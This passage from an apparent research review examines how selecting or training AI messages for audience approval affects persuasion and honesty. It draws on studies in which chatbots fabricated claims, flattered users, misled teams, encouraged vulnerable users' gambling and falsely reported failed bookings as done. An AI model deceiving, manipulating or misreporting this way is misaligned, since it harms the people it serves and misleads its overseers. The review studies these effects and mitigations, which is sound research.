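| Ten times as much computing in the writer's initial training | +1.59 pp |
| Reward-model selection, frontier writers | +0.63 pp |
| Personal information about the reader | +0.43 pp |
| Fine-tuning the writer on successful conversations | +0.26 pp (not significant) |

With an open-source writer model, selection produced about the same gain as the best set of instructions. The instructions take a few minutes to write, while selection requires twelve drafts and twelve scores for every reply. With a frontier writer model, the instructions produced more than three times the gain of selection. These figures come from different models and experiments, so adding them together would be wrong.

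The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, and the researchers attribute the difference in their persuasiveness to OpenAI's post-training, whose details are not public. So an ordinary product update changed persuasiveness more than five times as much as choosing from 12 or 20 drafts did for the average frontier model. The figure for computing power is less certain, because the researchers found no reliable relation between size and persuasiveness among the commercial models alone.

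Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated what a sender could achieve with the best combination of model, instructions, personal information and post-training. They trained a statistical model to predict which combinations would do best, then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp across all the conversations. Among the people in these 500 conversations who initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 pp. The estimate does not separate out the reward model's contribution, but the table suggests that most of the effect came from the choice of writer and its instructions.

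### More claims, and fewer accurate ones

Replies chosen by the reward model contained more factual claims. For the Llama models, selection added 1.15 claims per conversation, and participants' ratings of how much they had learned rose by 3.3 points out of 100. Participants also ended their conversations slightly sooner. With the small Llama model, the AI sent an average of 5.9 messages per conversation with selection and 6.4 without, so longer chats do not explain the larger effect.

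The researchers think some AI systems persuade better than others mainly because they give more information, but the amount of information seems to explain only a small part of the gain from selection. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30 pp increase in persuasion. At that rate, 1.15 more claims would add about 0.35 pp, or 15% of the 2.32 pp gain. Unless an additional claim increases persuasion much more when a model makes few of them, the rest of the gain must come from something else about the messages the reward model selected, perhaps claims that were more relevant to what the person had just said.

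Selection also made the claims less accurate. GPT-4o extracted the claims from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate. Selection reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 pp for the Llama models. For frontier models, it reduced the share by 1.20 pp in the second experiment and 0.30 pp in the third, but neither reduction was statistically significant.

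More claims and lower accuracy both increase the number of wrong claims. If a conversation contains five claims and 80% are accurate, one is wrong. With 1.15 more claims and 77.8% accuracy, about 1.4 are wrong.

False claims do not seem to make the chosen replies persuasive. In another part of the second experiment, the researchers explicitly told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 pp, but persuasion did not increase (−0.73 pp, not significant). A better explanation for the false claims is that training a scorer on attitudes does not penalize falsehoods that readers do not notice. In their later study, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

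The newer GPT-4o was 3.50 pp more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 pp lower. It lost 3.6 pp of accuracy for every point of persuasion gained, compared with about 1 pp for selection with the Llama models. Fine-tuning on successful conversations, by contrast, raised accuracy by 4.9 pp. The fine-tuned Llama models also gained nearly as much from selection as the others, so a sender could have combined fine-tuning with selection and probably made conversations both more persuasive and more accurate than at the start.

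### One month later

A month after the first experiment, the researchers asked participants about their attitudes again. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. The effect had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 percentage points in one set of conversations and from 9.0 to 3.7 in the other.

These conversations took place before the reward model existed, so they cannot show whether the gain from selection lasts. If the gain fades at the same rate as the rest of the effect, it would shrink in a month from 2.32 pp to about 0.9 pp for open-source writers, and from 0.63 pp to about 0.25 pp for frontier writers.

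It could also fade faster. In the same follow-up, people who had read a single 200-word message retained an effect of 3.0 pp, down from 6.1 pp. Conversation had been almost 3 pp more persuasive than the message on the day, but a month later the difference was 0.2 pp. One method's advantage over another can therefore disappear even when both have a lasting effect. An advantage gained from a reward model trained on answers given minutes after a chat might be especially likely to disappear, since that training would not favor arguments that people remember.

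The participants also differed from the people a campaign would want to reach. They were paid volunteers recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies, and were not representative of the UK. Adjusting for age, sex and education barely changed the main comparisons between models. A harder problem is that the participants had already agreed to take part in a study and set aside the time. Most continued past the second turn, though they didn't have to, but voters who receive an unexpected message from a political chatbot may not read even the first reply.

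Attitude change is also only a proxy for the actions many senders want. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on actions could be unrelated, and in which information-dense conversations did less to move people to political action. A charity using this reward model could end up choosing replies that improve donors' views of refugees without increasing their donations. To raise donations, it would probably need to train the reward model on donations.

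### Beating experts without choosing among drafts

In a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI system persuaded people more than human experts did, without selecting among replies. The study recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to use, had about eight hours of paid research time, and earned bonuses that depended on how they did against the AI. They moved opinions by 8.3 pp, which was 4.6 pp less than the AI.

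Forty-three of them then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's attitude and what the AI would have written in their place. Coaching raised their effect by an estimated 1.0 pp, which may have been chance. The AI still led by 4.1 pp. Its lead fell to 0.0 pp (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6 pp) only when it was held to human message lengths and writing speeds.

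The methods describe commercial models with written instructions and mention no reward model or choice among candidate replies. The lead of more than 4 pp therefore seems to have needed no search during the conversation. Its most obvious source is how much the AI could write. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, while the restricted one made about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But there were only 13 groups, and the number of claims tended to rise with message length, so this does not prove that the claims themselves persuaded people.

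The AI's strategy had already been selected. Its instruction to provide information had done best of the eight tested on real people in the earlier experiments. Choosing one strategy for every conversation takes much less computation than choosing each reply, and it had produced larger gains for frontier models.

If a reward model added the same 0.63 pp to the AI's effect in this study, the AI's lead over the debaters would grow from 4.6 pp to about 5.2 pp, an eighth of which would come from selection. This estimate is rough because the study used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose drafts may vary more or less than those of the 2025 models.

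Most of the AI's effect did not last. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp. The AI's lead of 1.5 pp was still statistically significant. In the separate experiment on donations to Save the Children, after four and a half months the researchers could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers on a new donation.

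Earlier comparisons between AI and people found a much smaller difference. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies published up to May 2025, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, which is indistinguishable from zero. Results varied a lot between studies.

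Two features of those studies may explain the contrast with the debaters. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are far weaker than the models of 2026. In seven of the twelve, the AI wrote a single message, often of fewer than 200 words, so it could not overwhelm anyone with information. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format and the subject mattered, and none had a significant effect by itself. Together the three explained 82% of the variation between studies, but with only twelve comparisons, several factors together can fit the data well by chance.

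The older results and the experiment with restricted messages both suggest that AI has little or no lead over people when it must be brief. Selection might be more useful for such short messages. A fundraising text message has no room for 37 claims, so its effect depends heavily on which two or three it contains. A system that has to wait before replying, as the restricted AI did for 92 seconds on average, could use the time to write and score many 50-word drafts. The methods of the debater study describe no such test. In the earlier experiments, the reward model chose among replies of whatever length the writer produced, so its gain of 0.63 pp with frontier models may not apply to messages this short.

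## Experiments that rehearse on a model of the player in choice tasks and games

In the attitude experiments, a reward model's choices measurably changed people's minds, but researchers had to infer the model's accuracy from that result. In simple games, where a player presses one of two buttons or hands over some money, researchers can check their model of the player more directly by comparing what it did with what real players then do.

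In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built computer opponents for three such games, using the same three steps for each. They first recorded people playing an ordinary version of the game and trained a small neural network, the simulated user, to predict each player's next move from the game so far. They then trained a second program, the opponent, against this network. The opponent controlled part of the game, such as which choices were rewarded, and learned to make the network behave as the researchers wanted. Finally, new people played against the opponent. In two of the games, the network followed each person's moves and gave the opponent an updated summary, so the opponent could adapt to that person.

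Training the opponent directly on people would have taken far too many games. With a simulated player, the researchers needed only recordings of ordinary play, and they could reuse them to train opponents with different goals.

### Two buttons that pay equally often

In the first game, a player chooses between two squares, left and right, 100 times and earns a cent whenever the chosen square pays. The opponent tries to make the player choose a target square as often as possible. Before each choice, it decides whether each square will pay. It has to make each square pay on exactly 25 trials, so it can't simply reward one side.

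Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on 484 people and tested the opponent on 157 others. The 157 chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected with no preference. The simulated player chose it 76.4% of the time. The real effect was therefore 20 percentage points, about three quarters of the simulated effect of 26.4.

The opponent usually began by rewarding the target until the player settled on it. After that, an occasional reward was enough to keep the player there, and the opponent could use up the other square's 25 rewards when the player was unlikely to choose it. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other square without success, so the opponent put a reward on the other square in the next trial, when they had just left it.

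The researchers also selected this opponent from 162 candidates, which came from evaluating 18 combinations of training settings at nine points during training. They kept the one with the best average over 2,000 simulated games. Because of the optimizer's curse, the selected opponent should do worse against real players than in simulation, but only slightly in this case. If simulated players vary with a standard deviation of about 17 points, as real ones did in a later experiment with this game, an average over 2,000 games has a standard error of 0.4 points. The highest scorer among 162 equally good opponents would then score only about 1 point above its true average, so most of the 6.4-point gap must have another cause.

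Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people in the test may have differed from those in the training data. They also discuss covariate shift, in which a model has to make predictions in situations unlike those it learned from. The network learned from ordinary games, but the opponent may push players into situations that seldom arise in them. The researchers kept the network small to limit this problem. If an opponent performs worse than expected, they propose retraining the network on the new games and repeating the process, which they expect would often converge.

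Training against the wrong simulated player does much more harm. The researchers trained another opponent against Q-learning, a standard model of a player who keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and tends to choose the option with the higher estimate. That opponent got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but it got the network trained on people to do so only 58.1% of the time. The opponent trained for people did similarly badly against Q-learners, who chose the target 55.2% of the time. A sender who tests messages on a plausible but mistaken model of the reader could likewise lose most of the benefit.

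### Lapses of attention and misplaced trust

The second game tests attention. People press the space bar when they see a common shape and hold back when they see a rare one, which appears on 10% of the 350 trials. The opponent controls only the timing of the rare shapes. It has no information about the individual player, which makes this game the closest of the three to an email campaign that sends everybody the same text.

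After training on data from 770 people, the opponent tended to put more of the rare shapes late in the game, when people made more mistakes. It couldn't put them all at the end, because players would then need to stay alert for only a short time. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 among people who saw the shapes in random order. Dezfouli and colleagues consider any significant change an achievement in such a simple task. But they collected data from the two groups at different times, so differences between the people could explain part of the 2.2-error gap.

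The third game requires planning over several rounds. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and can send some to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor sends 10 units and the trustee returns a third of the resulting 30, both finish the round with 20. People played the investor, and the computer opponent played the trustee.

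Dezfouli and colleagues trained one trustee to earn as much as possible and another to make both players' total earnings equal. They trained both against the same simulated investor, which was itself trained on data from 232 people playing against random repayments. The selfish trustee repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once investors trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. With 209 real investors, it earned significantly more than random repayments did. The fair trustee, with 155 investors, left a significantly smaller gap between the two players' earnings than either the selfish trustee or random repayments. Both trustees did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

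The researchers changed only the trustee's goal, and the same simulated investor helped produce either an exploitative trustee or a fair one. Each trustee did better than the other at its own goal with real people, so the rehearsal ranked them correctly. But the two trustees differ far more than sixteen competent replies to a donor would, and the experiments tested too few opponents on people to estimate ρ, the ranking accuracy.

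### Does optimization beat intuition?

Dezfouli and colleagues did not compare their opponents with hand-designed ones. The game with two squares came from a project meant to make that comparison. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced a competition in which researchers would submit schedules of rewards, with the same limit of 25 for each option. Some would base their schedules on psychological principles or common sense, which Dan and Loewenstein call choice architecture. Others would optimize theirs on a quantitative model of the player, or choice engineering.

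A fixed schedule sets every reward before the game starts, while an adaptive one responds to the player's choices. About 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules satisfy the rules, so nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them on people. A computer can instead search for a good one using a simulated player.

To show the possible advantage, Dan and Loewenstein first tested reward schedules on a simulated Q-learner. They compared an intuitive schedule, which put the target's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end, with schedules optimized for Q-learning and others optimized for CATIE. CATIE is a model that combines several tendencies, including inertia and sensitivity to trends.

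| Schedule tested on a simulated Q-learner | Choices of the target |
|---|---|
| Fixed, from intuition | 55% |
| Fixed, optimized for Q-learning | 64% |
| Fixed, optimized for CATIE | 53% |
| Adaptive, optimized for Q-learning | 70% |
| Adaptive, optimized for CATIE | 52% |

With the right model, optimization gained 9 points over intuition, and adapting to the player gained another 6. Both optimized schedules did worse than intuition when the model was wrong. Real people follow neither formula exactly, so the simulation could not show which approach would win the competition.

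Hebrew University's press release *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the most effective schedule was based on CATIE and significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. This claim must concern the fixed schedules, because an adaptive entry did better than all of them. The release does not give the size of the advantage, but a competing team's accounts make an estimate possible.

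That team entered both kinds of schedule. Its two adaptive entries averaged 70.4% and 69.2%. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) gives confidence intervals of 3 to 8 points and 2 to 7 points for their leads over the best fixed schedule, so that schedule must have reached about 65%. The team's own best fixed schedule, which it designed by intuition, reached roughly 64%, according to *Behind RaCaS*, an account of how the team designed its entries. That result was not significantly different from the winner's.

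So the best engineered schedule beat one good intuitive schedule by only about 1 point, which may have been chance. The release can still be right that engineering beat the intuitive schedules as a group. Rehearsal may do more to protect a designer from a poor schedule than to improve on a good one. The designer still needs the right model, though, and it is easy to choose the wrong one, as the failure of schedules based on Q-learning shows.

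The winning adaptive entries also came from intuition. Colleagues who tried the team's early schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic, so the team designed RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), which rewards the target in a simple pattern, at first on every second choice and later on every third, fourth and fifth. The pattern stops if the player tries the other option and resumes when the player commits to the target again. Most of the other option's rewards come at the same time as a reward on the target or at the end of the game.

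Across both versions, 262 people chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the 70% that Dezfouli's opponent achieved in the same game after extensive training on a simulated player. The two experiments used different people, so the true difference could be a few points in either direction. Still, the results give no sign that training on a simulated player worked better than a good psychological idea. The RaCaS team also rehearsed, refining its design through trials on people it knew. Their remarks suggested the idea in the first place, and a model that only predicts button presses couldn't have made them.

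Players gained nothing from the pattern. Under RaCaS they earned about as many rewards as they would have by choosing at random, and those who split their choices roughly evenly earned 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

### An assistant that misleads its team

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method on groups. Each of 25 teams had three university students and an AI assistant. The students answered trivia questions and decided after each one how much weight to give every member's answer, including the assistant's. Their score depended on how much weight they gave the correct answers. In the first 10 of 25 rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In the last 15, it could mislead the team, and it used a model of the team's trust to plan when to do so.

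Thirteen of the teams faced an assistant with a trust model trained on data from human teams. The other twelve faced one with a cognitive model, a formula from earlier research in which trust depends on how often a teammate has been right and wrong. Average scores fell in both groups. The fall was statistically significant with the data-trained model (p < 0.01) but not with the cognitive model (p = 0.12), and the difference between the two was also significant (p < 0.05).

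The data-trained model was also better at predicting how teams would distribute their trust. The cognitive model's predictions were worse than assuming that everyone received equal weight. This fits the two-option game, where a search against a poor model achieved little. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the models, because the two assistants also had somewhat different goals and planned different distances ahead.

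It is also unclear how much of the damage came from planning. Musaffar and colleagues compared each attack with the earlier rounds, not with an assistant that gave the same number of wrong answers at random. Wrong answers from a trusted teammate would probably have lowered the scores even without planned timing. The teams learned to give the data-trained assistant's answers less weight, but only after it had lowered their scores.

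### Messages to other players in Diplomacy

In the game Diplomacy, players negotiate in their own words, then move armies and fleets under fixed rules. Meta's Cicero played it with people in 2022 and filtered its candidate messages partly by their predicted effect on the other players.

Cicero's human-level play shows that a program can negotiate successfully while using such a filter, but it does not show how much the filter helped. Cicero also had to choose good moves and write sensible messages, and it might have done nearly as well without that part of the filter.

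In theory, a filter gains less than sending the highest-scoring draft. If a program discards the lowest-scoring quarter of its drafts and sends one of the others at random, the gain in the normal model is 0.42ρσ, where σ is the spread of the drafts' real effects. Sending the highest-scoring of sixteen drafts gains 1.77ρσ, about four times as much. A filter could be worth more than this if a few drafts are disastrous, for example if they reveal a planned attack to its target.

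### From simple games to open conversation

The best reason to expect these results to carry over to message testing is that they were achieved with crude simulated players. Dezfouli's networks had at most ten internal units and learned from a few hundred people, yet opponents trained against them influenced new people in three different games. A language model that plays a donor has learned from far more human behaviour. The simulation also didn't need to be exact, since the effect on real people in the two-option game was about three quarters of the simulated effect.

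In the trust game, as in conversation, an early concession can bring a benefit later. The selfish trustee found this plan through simulation alone, then used it on people it had not played before. Tree search over dialogue applies the same principle when it delays asking for money until the donor seems ready to give.

But simulated players are much easier to build for small games. In the trust game, the researchers grouped investments into five ranges and allowed five repayments, giving 25 possible combinations per round. Their 232 training players produced 2,320 rounds, an average of 93 for each combination. Nearly every reply in a conversation is new, so a simulated donor has to predict reactions to sentences that nobody in its training data received. Covariate shift could therefore do much more damage than it did in these games, especially if the search tends to select unusual messages.

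The opponents also had control that a persuader lacks, because they decided what the players earned and could hide the rewards on the option that a player had not chosen. A charity can only describe what a donation would achieve, and the donor can check the claim or ask a friend. Few people have strong feelings about choosing the left or right square on a screen, so raising their choice of one square from 50% to 70% is probably easier than changing a donor's mind about refugees.

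Repetition also helped the opponent in the two-option game, which saw 100 choices from each player and could adjust after every one. A fundraiser may get four or five replies, and someone sending a single email gets at most one before the recipient decides. Musaffar and colleagues raise a similar problem with feedback. Their model needs accurate information about who was right, which is available immediately in trivia but often arrives late or not at all in real tasks. They consider their attack largely ineffective in real-world settings.

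Research on nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented, is another reason not to expect effects of the same size outside the laboratory. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the average nudge had an effect of 0.04 standard deviations after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. RaCaS had an effect of 1.16 standard deviations in its game, though the two figures describe different interventions. The team thinks better settings could make RaCaS stronger, but accepts that the effect may shrink in more complex settings, where people have more to consider than they did in the game, which only asked them to choose between two options for a small reward.

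## Studies run mainly in simulation: gains and side effects

Dezfouli and colleagues trained opponents on simulated players, then tested them against real ones. Other studies rely almost entirely on simulation. One language model writes the messages, another simulates the audience that selects them, and a simulated audience also judges the result.

A study run mainly in simulation can show how selection changes what a writer produces. Researchers can compare thousands of messages from before and after selection, and they can test misleading messages on simulated gamblers or smokers when it would be unethical to mislead real ones. But the study can't show how strongly real readers would react. If the same simulated donor both picks a draft and judges it, the two judgments agree, so the donor's ranking accuracy, ρ, is close to 1. If ρ is 0.4 when the same rankings are compared with real donors'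 responses, and the drafts' effects vary as much in reality as in simulation, a simulated gain of 10 pence corresponds to a real gain of only 4 pence.

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to persuade. It won full acceptance from 52.5% of simulated people, compared with 25.8% for the best off-the-shelf model. These figures don't measure how many real patients or employees the trained model would persuade.

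### Selling products, candidates and news

El and Zou (2025) used simulated audiences to train two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their title, *Moloch's Bargain*, refers to competitive success gained by sacrificing honest and safe behaviour. In three separate tasks, the models wrote a sales pitch from an Amazon description of an electronics product, a campaign statement from the biography of a candidate for Congress, and a social media post from a news article. The post was meant to get likes. The models were always instructed to stay faithful to the source.

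For each item, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty people, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who each commented on both messages and chose one. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, had the model imitate the message that the majority chose and the reasoning that led to it. This method uses best-of-two selection to train the model in advance. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict all twenty comments, from which it could learn what made a message work.

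El and Zou then had the trained and untrained models each write a message for each of 1,024 new items, and the simulated audience chose between them. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. In the table, a lead is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points. The other rows give the share of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

| | Qwen, choices only | Qwen, with comments | Llama, choices only | Llama, with comments |
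|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** lead | +0.1 | +0.5 | +6.3 | +5.9 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.4% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.4% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| **Elections:** lead | +2.4 | +3.0 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 30.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 24.5% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| **Social media:** lead | +5.4 | +7.5 | +2.8 | +2.4 |
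| Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.0% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 6.6% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.7% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.2% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The paper's abstract reports these results as percentage increases and pairs some gains with side effects from different training runs. It lists a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain came from Llama trained on choices only, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, and the 14.0% rise came from Llama trained with comments. For elections, the 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama, but the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric came from Qwen. The social media figures all came from one run, Qwen trained with comments: 7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. A "6.3% increase in sales" means that the trained model won 56.3%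 of contests with the untrained model, not that it sold 6.3% more.

### How solid are the harms?

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more flagged pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, flagging 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% before training and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% after. The rise comes almost entirely from the low 1.76% reading.

The evidence that disinformation rose in Qwen's social media posts is much stronger. The count went from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024 posts, a difference of roughly four standard errors if we treat the two sets as independent samples. By the same calculation, no change in the sales or election tasks reaches two standard errors. Still, 18 of the 20 comparisons showed an increase, which would be surprising if training had no effect, even though the comparisons are not independent.

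The definitions of harm are also rather crude. Any number that is not in the source counts as disinformation. This catches a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but it misses false claims without numbers. Charged phrases such as "take back" count as populist rhetoric, though a candidate can use them without saying anything false. The misrepresentation check is closer to the ordinary idea of deception. For example, one pitch from a trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description never mentioned.

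To validate the checks, El and Zou labelled 100 messages by hand, ten harmful and ten harmless for each kind of harm. GPT-4o's labels matched theirs on 18 of the 20 messages for every kind except unsafe encouragement, where they matched on 16 and GPT-4o missed four of the ten harmful messages. Ten harmless messages are too few to test a check for something so rare. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches, those errors alone could account for all the misrepresentation found in Qwen's pitches before training, yet a test on ten honest pitches would show no error nine times out of ten. But a constant rate of false alarms would not explain an increase.

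El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city. The leads were about as large or larger. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation again rose, by 19% and 18% on average, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. GPT-4o-mini played both audiences, so the repeat didn't test the effect of having a different model play the readers. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a commentary on the paper, calls the small number of simulated personas a significant limitation.

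### The test with real buyers

El and Zou claim that the gains carry over to people, based on a test of the sales task. They showed people recruited online 49 pairs of product descriptions. In each pair, one description came from the untrained Llama and the other from Llama trained with comments. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had chosen it 55.9% of the time.

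Their significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, although about nineteen people judged each pair. If the true preference varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error rises from 1.6 to about 2.7 points. The 6.2-point lead would still be 2.3 standard errors, so the gain is probably real, but its close match with the simulation could easily be due to chance.

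The test covers one of the three tasks and one of the two models, and nobody spent any money. It also provides almost no evidence about deception, because at a rate of 2.6% only about one of the 49 trained descriptions would contain a misrepresentation, and participants had no original description to check it against.

False claims can't explain much of Llama's sales gain. After training with comments, an additional 0.3% of its pitches contained claims that GPT-4o flagged as false. Even if every one of those pitches went from a certain loss to a certain win, they would account for only 0.3 points of the 5.9-point gain in win rate. For Qwen's social media posts, the same limit is 3.1 of 7.5 points. Unless GPT-4o missed a great many false claims, the simulated audience mostly rewarded something else, perhaps livelier writing.

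### How approval can select for falsehood

The instructions in these experiments forbade false claims. Selection can still make them more common, because a writer's drafts vary in honesty to begin with. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, a 2026 study of AI agents trading with one another, gives an idea of how much. A classifier labelled 12.6% of 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims, though nothing in the set-up was designed to provoke them.

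Suppose one of the charity's drafts says that five pounds feeds a child for a month, when it really feeds one for a week. The simulated donor cannot check the claim, so she finds the false draft more appealing. The scorer measures only her approval, so the false draft wins. If the charity then trains its chatbot on winning drafts, the next batch will contain more false claims like this.

Even a small scoring advantage makes false claims more common among the winning drafts. If 10% of drafts contain a false claim and those drafts score half a standard deviation higher on average, 20% of the winners contain one when the charity chooses from 16 drafts, and 34% when it chooses from 1,000.

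Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an exact formula for the effect of best-of-N selection on any trait:

change in the trait's frequency = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here g is 1 if a draft has the trait and 0 if not, U is the share of possible drafts that score no higher than that draft, and Cov is the covariance across the writer's ordinary drafts. Raising U to a high power gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring drafts, so a trait becomes more common if it is overrepresented among them and rarer if it is underrepresented.

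Shapira and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They used public reward models to score replies to factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, comparing 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on these questions and less common on the rest. Selecting for approval can therefore make messages more honest if the scorer usually gives truthful replies higher scores.

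### Telling vulnerable users apart

El and Zou's models wrote one message for everybody. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had earlier studied a chatbot that could adapt to each user, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B on ratings from simulated users, repeatedly using the best-rated sixteenth of its conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

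In one of the four settings, users asked for help with problems such as gambling or smoking, and the chatbot learned to encourage these harmful habits. In another, users tried to book tickets with a tool that failed, and it learned to claim that the bookings had succeeded. It also learned to leave out the risks when users asked whether to try something dangerous, and to agree with extreme views when they raised political questions.

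Not everyone would reward a counsellor for encouraging their gambling, so the researchers divided the simulated users into two groups. One group's profiles described gullible or dependent people, who rated harmful encouragement highly, and the other's described independent people, who did not. Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their profiles and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This behaviour earned the best ratings from both groups. The chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

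The researchers wrote the simulated vulnerable users to reward bad advice, so the study can't show how many real people would. They used no real participants because repeatedly deploying such chatbots would be costly and possibly unethical. The experiment does show that a large majority of sensible users doesn't protect a vulnerable minority when the system can tell the two groups apart. A search that scores drafts on a simulated copy of each donor could have the same effect without any training. If a donor's profile suggests that she gives in to guilt, a guilt-inducing draft will score highest for her but not for other donors.

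Later work found a further weakness in training on user ratings. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model give false information to all its users.

### Are simulated audiences easier to fool?

These studies exaggerate the reward for lying if simulated readers believe things that real people would doubt, and there is some reason to suspect they do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared language models' judgments of online arguments with people's reports of whether those arguments had changed their views. Agreement beyond chance was slight, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals. An invented statistic might therefore impress a simulated donor more than a real one, though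 a misleading emotional story might impress the simulated donor less. El and Zou also note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication.

But AI persuaders can still mislead real people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), they steered real quiz takers towards wrong answers more successfully than people who were paid to do so. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders were somewhat more successful when arguing for true answers than for false ones, but they often convinced people of false answers too.

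Accuracy also fell when Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues selected replies with a reward model trained on real attitude change, which is the best evidence against the objection. The fall was only about 2 percentage points, so simulation seems to predict the direction of the change correctly but may exaggerate its size. In both kinds of study, readers usually could not check the claims before they reacted.

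### Penalties and filters

The obvious remedy is to make honesty part of the score. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, with historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and tried to convince a simulated juror, using a fixed list of evidence. Any claim about evidence not on the list counted as invented, which made fabrication easier to spot.

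Training models to persuade a sceptical juror, with a reward only for changing the juror's belief, raised the belief shift from 0.49 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the smaller model, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not favour it over fabrication.

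Wei and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy the prosecutor used, out of a set of eleven that included false information and threats. This reduced the number of such strategies by 55% to 57%. When they first trained the model on honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini and then applied the penalty, the reduction was 60% to 72%. Coercion fell more than distortion did. The penalty also made the prosecutor less persuasive. With the penalty alone, the belief shift grew by 26% to 27%, compared with 76% and 132% in the runs without a penalty, which used slightly different instructions.

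The measured reduction may overstate the real one, because the same language model played the juror, determined which strategies to penalise and counted the strategies afterwards. A prosecutor could lower its count partly by learning to use distortions that the model misses.

Milder measures had little lasting effect. Instructions that listed the forbidden strategies helped at first, but the effect wore off during training. Teaching the prosecutor to recognise its own fabrications made it nearly perfect at spotting them, but it still used misaligned strategies about as often as before.

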